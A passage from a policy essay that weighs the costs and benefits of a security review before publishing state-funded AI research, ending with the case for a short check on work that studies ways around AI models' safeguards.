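Reviewers may become less careful with practice. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that officials who mostly review harmless projects may come to expect the next one to be harmless too. Reviewers would also see only part of the field. The federal government funded about 53% of basic research in the United States in 2013, so a review limited to federal grants would have missed almost half of it. Private companies do much of the leading work in AI, so a state program's review would miss many of the results most likely to matter. It might also put publicly funded researchers at a disadvantage against companies that can use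 a risky method without publishing it.

A permanent power to delay papers is also easy to abuse. Outsiders still do not know exactly why the US government's AI testing center stopped publishing its research. A minister who wanted to hide an embarrassing evaluation could use an office that routinely delays papers for security reasons. The alternative is to publish by default and bring in outside experts only when researchers or staff see a specific danger, as the protein team did.

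These objections are strong enough to rule out requiring a board's permission for every paper. They are weaker against a ten-day check followed by automatic release, though even then American researchers might lose their export exemption. A program that mostly funds theory or ordinary evaluations could reasonably do without the check. A program that studies ways around models' safeguards has a better reason to adopt it despite these drawbacks, because a single paper could expose many systems to attack before their developers have time to respond.
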